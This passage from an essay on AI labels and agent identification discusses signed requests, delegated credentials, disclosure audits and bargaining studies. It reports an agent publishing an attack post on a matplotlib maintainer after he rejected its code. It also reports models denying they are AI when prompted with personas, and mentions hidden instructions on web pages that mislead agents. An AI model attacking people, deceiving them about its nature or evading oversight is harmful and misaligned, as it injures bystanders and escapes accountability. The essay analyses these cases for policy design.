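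A global platform could satisfy several laws with one label that included "AI" and the Chinese words in large enough type. This would be simple to run, and people everywhere would learn the same mark. But if the platform also adopted the broadest rule on what to label, its users would see the mark on far more harmless content.

The earlier formula shows how much this could reduce the gain in discernment. Using the German estimate of about 11 points for the combined effect of a label, a narrow rule that labels 40% of false posts and 10% of true ones would raise discernment by 3.3 points. If a broad rule labels 50% of false posts and 40% of true ones, the gain falls to 1.1 points, even though more false posts carry a label. These shares are invented, and the calculation leaves out habituation. Including it would probably make the broad rule look worse.

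The platform could instead follow the law of each viewer's country. Then a post might carry a label in Delhi and none in Los Angeles, and a screenshot shared in another country would still show the label, or lack of one, from the country where it was taken. Companies can create similar confusion within a single country. PPC Land describes how one brand's agencies and freelancers might each apply a different compliant label.

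### Work on a common mark

EuroDIG calls for states to take a more unified approach because AI material circulates globally. Much of the international work so far concerns data rather than what people see. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs a collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO has also been working on a standard based on the C2PA's Content Credentials. In 2025 it published part of JPEG Trust, a framework for recording where a picture came from and who changed it.

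Shared data would let a platform in any country recognise a file from another country and add the local label, so the visible marks could differ without the information getting lost. The labels could still mean different things, though. The C2PA's visible symbol, the letters "CR" in a rounded shape, shows only that a file has a record of its history. Both genuine photographs and AI pictures can carry it, so someone who reads it as "AI" or "authentic" will sometimes be wrong.

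A voluntary task force under the code is to develop the EU icon further. Bontcheva and colleagues give it the job of producing an audio version and exploring a second layer that people could open to see what AI had changed. Few people are likely to open that layer, judging by Meta's figure that one user in 17,000 engages with its AI labels.

The letters "AI" could become the shared part of AI labels by default, since both the EU's code and China's standard accept them. The radiation triangle became a standard only after tests in eleven countries, and governments could test the letters in the same way fairly cheaply. Agreeing on which content should carry them would be much harder, because China wants to label most of what AI produces, while the EU wants to label mainly content that might deceive people.

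## AI agents acting on someone's behalf: marks for websites and for people

An "AI" label on a picture describes something that already exists, but an AI agent takes actions. It is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as sending emails, booking appointments, buying things and posting comments. The people it deals with may therefore need to know more than that it is an AI.

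Suppose Daniel asks an agent to find a plumber. The agent emails six plumbers for quotes, accepts one and turns down the rest. The plumbers are bystanders, because only Daniel chose to use the agent, but unlike the pedestrian at the kerb, they have to answer it. They probably want to know who will pay, whether the agent can commit Daniel to a booking, and how to reach him if something goes wrong. They may also care that an agent can request quotes with almost no effort. If each quote takes 20 minutes, six plumbers spend a total of two hours competing for one job, and sixty would spend twenty hours.

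### What thirty agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation of whether the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. They did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose it anyway. They asked the companies for corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents.

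Websites often can't recognise the agents either. Only seven of the 30 had published stable identifiers that a website could check. These are a user-agent string (a line of text a program sends to identify itself) and the range of network addresses the agent uses. Anyone can copy the text, so the website needs the addresses to confirm it. Six agents sent text resembling that of a Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

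Thirteen of the 30 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and the vendors generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business can create an agent from a template and have it start work whenever a database record changes. Passing on the duty makes some sense, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business knows whom the agent will contact. But the business can't inspect the underlying model, and disclosure then depends on thousands of customers, many of whom may never think about it. In the EU, Article 50 limits how far a provider can hand over this duty.

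### Signed requests and agent IDs

One proposal is for agents to sign their web requests, much as image generators sign their metadata. Each time an agent requests a page or submits a form, its software attaches a signature, which the website checks against the public key of the company that runs the agent. If it matches, the request came from that company's agent, so another program can no longer impersonate the agent just by copying a line of text. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that did this.

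The signature identifies the company's agent but not the person using it. If Daniel's agent books a plumber through a website and Daniel never pays, the plumber learns little from knowing that the request came from ChatGPT Agent.

An agent ID could fill that gap. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes delegated credentials, which trace an agent's authority back to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. Daniel would authorise his agent to request quotes and make one booking, and the credential would record that permission. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, it could pass on only some of its powers, such as requesting quotes. Anyone who received a message from the second agent could trace that agent's authority back to Daniel.

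Existing standards handle the first step fairly well, but Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for checking a longer chain, and no single standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Many organisations have not taken the first step. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If several agents share one key, a record of its use doesn't show which one acted.

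A valid credential doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will behave well. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and a hidden instruction on a web page can mislead the agent.

### Asking the agent whether it is an AI

Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", in which a model discloses that it is an AI when asked, so the mark appears in the model's own answers. Developers could train models to do this, or add software that detects the question and corrects a false answer.

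Their audit covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI. They tested each model ten times on every combination of 20 ways of asking and 35 versions of the instructions, giving 7,000 answers per model. They counted evasive answers as failures.

| Instructions to the model | How often it said it was an AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always in most models, but much less often in Hume's EVI |
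| Play a character, such as Jane, aged 20 | Under half the time in most models |
| Play the character and never break from it | Less often still |
| Play the character and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% in all six |
| The same, with a rule added at the start to disclose when asked | Below 25% |

The last row shows that a company can't reliably solve the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions. But the audit tested only single questions in English, on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

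The proposal has another gap for agents. Gausen and colleagues count "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, but not questions about a role or persona, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" If Daniel's agent signs its emails with his name and a plumber asks "Is this Daniel?", the rule doesn't clearly require it to disclose anything. Even the answer "I am an AI" would not tell the plumber who wanted the work. And when an agent fills in a booking form, there is no conversation in which the plumber could ask.

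### From an ID to something a plumber can see

Only one of these marks reaches a person without further work:

| Mark | Who checks it | What it shows | Would the plumber see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | The website's software | Which company's agent sent the request | No |
| Agent ID | The recipient's software | Who authorised the agent, and to do what | Only if the software displays it |
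| Disclosure on request | The person who asks | That the other party is an AI | Yes, after asking |

An email program could turn an agent ID into a visible mark. In a hypothetical design, a company would check Daniel's identity, then give his agent a credential listing what it could do and when its authority expired. The agent would sign each email and attach the credential. The plumber's email program would check the signature and credential, then display a line such as "Sent by an AI agent for Daniel Price. It can make bookings." A button beside the line would send a message to Daniel himself.

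The program would have to show the line outside the message, where senders can't write, because otherwise anyone could imitate it by typing the same words. The line should also leave out some of what the credential contains. If Daniel had authorised the agent to spend up to £200, any plumber who saw that limit would know they could charge that much.

People could still overlook the line, as they overlooked company names in browsers. It might work better if the program showed it when the plumber was about to accept the job, when knowing who will pay matters most. But the plumber would benefit only if email companies agreed on a format and agents used it.

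### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to speed up some of the code. The account ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent themselves.

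The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal with the comment "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent" and said the task was for human contributors, according to DeepakNess in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*. About half an hour later, the agent replied with a link to a post on its website that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping.

Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code, partly to protect its volunteers' time. Shambaugh had set this task aside for new programmers to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this effort is wasted on an AI agent.

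The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They called the project a social experiment and said they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

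Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are only his estimates, and he was the post's target, but he details the evidence for each possibility. For example, the agent produced long posts faster than a person could have written them, but nobody can verify the operator's account.

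### What a mark would have changed

The AI in this case was not really hidden. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), the agent used a made-up human identity, but its website disclosed that it was an AI. The programmer Willison (2026) also noticed that its profile had a suspicious string of crab, prawn and lobster emoji, which people associate with OpenClaw. A clear "AI agent" badge might have saved Shambaugh a visit to the website, but he would still have rejected the change.

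An AI badge on the attack post might not have helped much either. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Some of those readers may not have realised that an AI wrote the post. But Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label didn't make a written argument less persuasive, and readers could agree with a complaint about gatekeeping regardless of who made it.

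An ID that led to the operator could have made more difference, because Shambaugh, or the website that hosted the project, could have asked the operator to take the post down and stop the agent. The operator might also have supervised the agent more closely, knowing that people could trace it. The ID would have been useful whichever of Shambaugh's three explanations was right. If a person ordered the attack, an AI badge could have helped them blame it on the machine.

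Disclosing the agent's instructions might have served as a warning. They included "Don't stand down" and described the agent as "a scientific programming God". But they also included a rule against being an asshole, and none of them ordered an attack, so even a careful reader might not have predicted one.

Other maintainers share the concern about responsibility. The same agent sent a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, where members pointed out that their rules assumed a human was in charge. In the agent's case, according to one message, "no human will be held accountable" (quoted in Manita and Amari, *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, 2026). *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reviews nine documents by maintainers on AI contributions. Seven named accountability as a problem, and none named volume. Volume can still cause harm, though. The software project curl stopped rewarding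 people for reporting security flaws after poor AI-written reports overwhelmed it.

### How people treat a partner marked as an AI

No field experiment seems to have compared how outsiders treat marked and unmarked agents that act for a private person, though research on agents is moving quickly and a recent one may exist. The study of chatbot calls to Chinese truck drivers comes closest, but that chatbot worked for a company.

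The best laboratory evidence comes from *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). In the study, 2,234 Americans played a game in which three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players stayed in the same group for ten rounds and saw each opponent labelled as a human or an AI. All the players were human, and none knew their own label.

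| Average in groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled as AIs earned about 18% less. Opponents left them out slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. They earned less even when all three players agreed to the split.

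In some groups, the instructions said the AI was acting on behalf of a human, as Daniel's agent would. The gap in those groups was 14.8 pence a round, compared with 16 pence where the AI supposedly acted for itself, so there is little sign that mentioning the human helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 8 pence to an increase of about 7, which means that mentioning the human could have halved the gap or widened it.

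Humans made every decision, so the label gave no information about how a player would behave, and people who responded to it were not calibrating their trust. The gap also showed no clear change over the ten rounds. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, labels helped players learn that the bots were more generous, but here there was no such difference to learn. Real agents may bargain differently from people, so someone facing one might have better reasons to make a lower offer.

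If the result holds outside the laboratory, disclosing that an agent is an AI hurts the person it acts for. Daniel might pay more for his plumber because his agent disclosed this. He would then have a reason to hide that he is using an AI, much as firms do on sales calls.

A mark might also change what information people are willing to receive. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 people to judge messages containing private information, such as a friend telling someone about another person's trauma. People who imagined receiving the messages found most of those that fully identified someone less acceptable when an AI agent sent them. But they were more willing to accept detailed messages about other people if nobody could identify those people. These are stated preferences about imagined messages, so they don't show how people would treat an agent that actually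 wrote to them.

### Privacy for the person behind the agent

An ID that names Daniel to every website would reveal more than he reveals when he browses on his own. He can read a newspaper's free pages or look up an illness without giving his name. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) want agents to identify both themselves and the people they act for, except where a person could have acted anonymously. In those cases, the agent should be able to prove that somebody authorised it without saying who.

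A number plate works in a similar way, because the police can use it to find a car's owner but pedestrians can't. The body that issued Daniel's credential could keep his name on file and release it only for a serious complaint. That would probably have been enough in the matplotlib case. But somebody would have to decide which complaints were serious, and the issuer would hold a tempting record of what people's agents had been doing. The agent would also need a different ID for each website, or the websites could combine their records and track Daniel across them.

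### Websites that shut marked agents out

Once agents identify themselves, a website can block them all with a single rule. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* already restrict automated access in their terms of service. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. According to Pattison and colleagues, a preliminary injunction in the case that followed points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the website as well as the user.

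Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent instead. A website could still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, but not simply to protect itself from competition. It would also have to disclose what it blocks, because some websites secretly slow agents down or turn them away. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act.

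One of the paper's authors works for Imbue, an AI company, and websites have reasonable complaints too. Some platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one person's question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. Agents may also never load the advertisements that pay for a page. A website that loses money on every agent will find it easiest to refuse the ones that identify themselves honestly, so a rule requiring identification probably has to come with some right of access.

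Software projects give an early example of how people respond to these marks. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers give for rejecting poor AI contributions, one of which is that an AI has signed the work. A contributor who learns this can improve the code, but removing the signature is easier.

### Work shared between a person and an AI

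Daniel might dictate an email to the plumber for the agent to tidy up, approve a draft that the agent wrote, or never see the message. A single "AI" mark would cover all three cases, though only in the last would the email be sent without anyone checking it.

Some projects use finer labels. OpenInfra, which supports open-source infrastructure software, requires "Generated-By" for work that an AI produced and "Assisted-By" for work it only helped with. This gives reviewers more information, but contributors have to judge which label applies. LLVM, a project that makes programming tools, also requires a person to read AI-written work before submitting it, take full responsibility for it and answer questions about it. Of the six organisations that Manita and Amari compared, only LLVM and matplotlib had rules explicitly covering agents that act without a human.

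Labelling a personal message as partly AI-written can hurt the sender's reputation. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes experiments in which some messages carried the sentence "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Readers took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. That may be fair for an apology, where effort is part of the point, but it hardly matters in a request for a plumbing quote.

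When an agent sends a message, it may be more useful to mark who approved it than who wrote it. If the email said "Daniel has not read this email", the plumber would know to confirm the booking before buying parts. If Daniel had read and approved it, the plumber could treat it like any other customer's email, whoever wrote it.

### People who will not mark their agents

Someone who wants to flood plumbers with fake bookings won't register the agent. People can run OpenClaw on their own computers, where no company can require an ID. Manita and Amari cite a security firm that found more than 41,000 copies exposed to the internet.

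A website could refuse any agent without a valid ID, but an unmarked agent can pretend to be a person using Chrome. To keep it out, the website would have to make visitors prove that they are human, which takes time and perhaps reduces their privacy. That may be worthwhile before a large payment, but not before someone reads a page of plumbing advice.

Criminals can also obtain valid IDs, just as a security researcher obtained a genuine certificate for a company called "Stripe, Inc." An ID helps only if the issuer checked who was behind it and can withdraw it after a complaint. A plumber who lost a day to a fake booking could report the ID, and the issuer could stop the same person from getting another. If the agent had no ID, the plumber could block the sender's email address, but the sender could open a new one in a minute.
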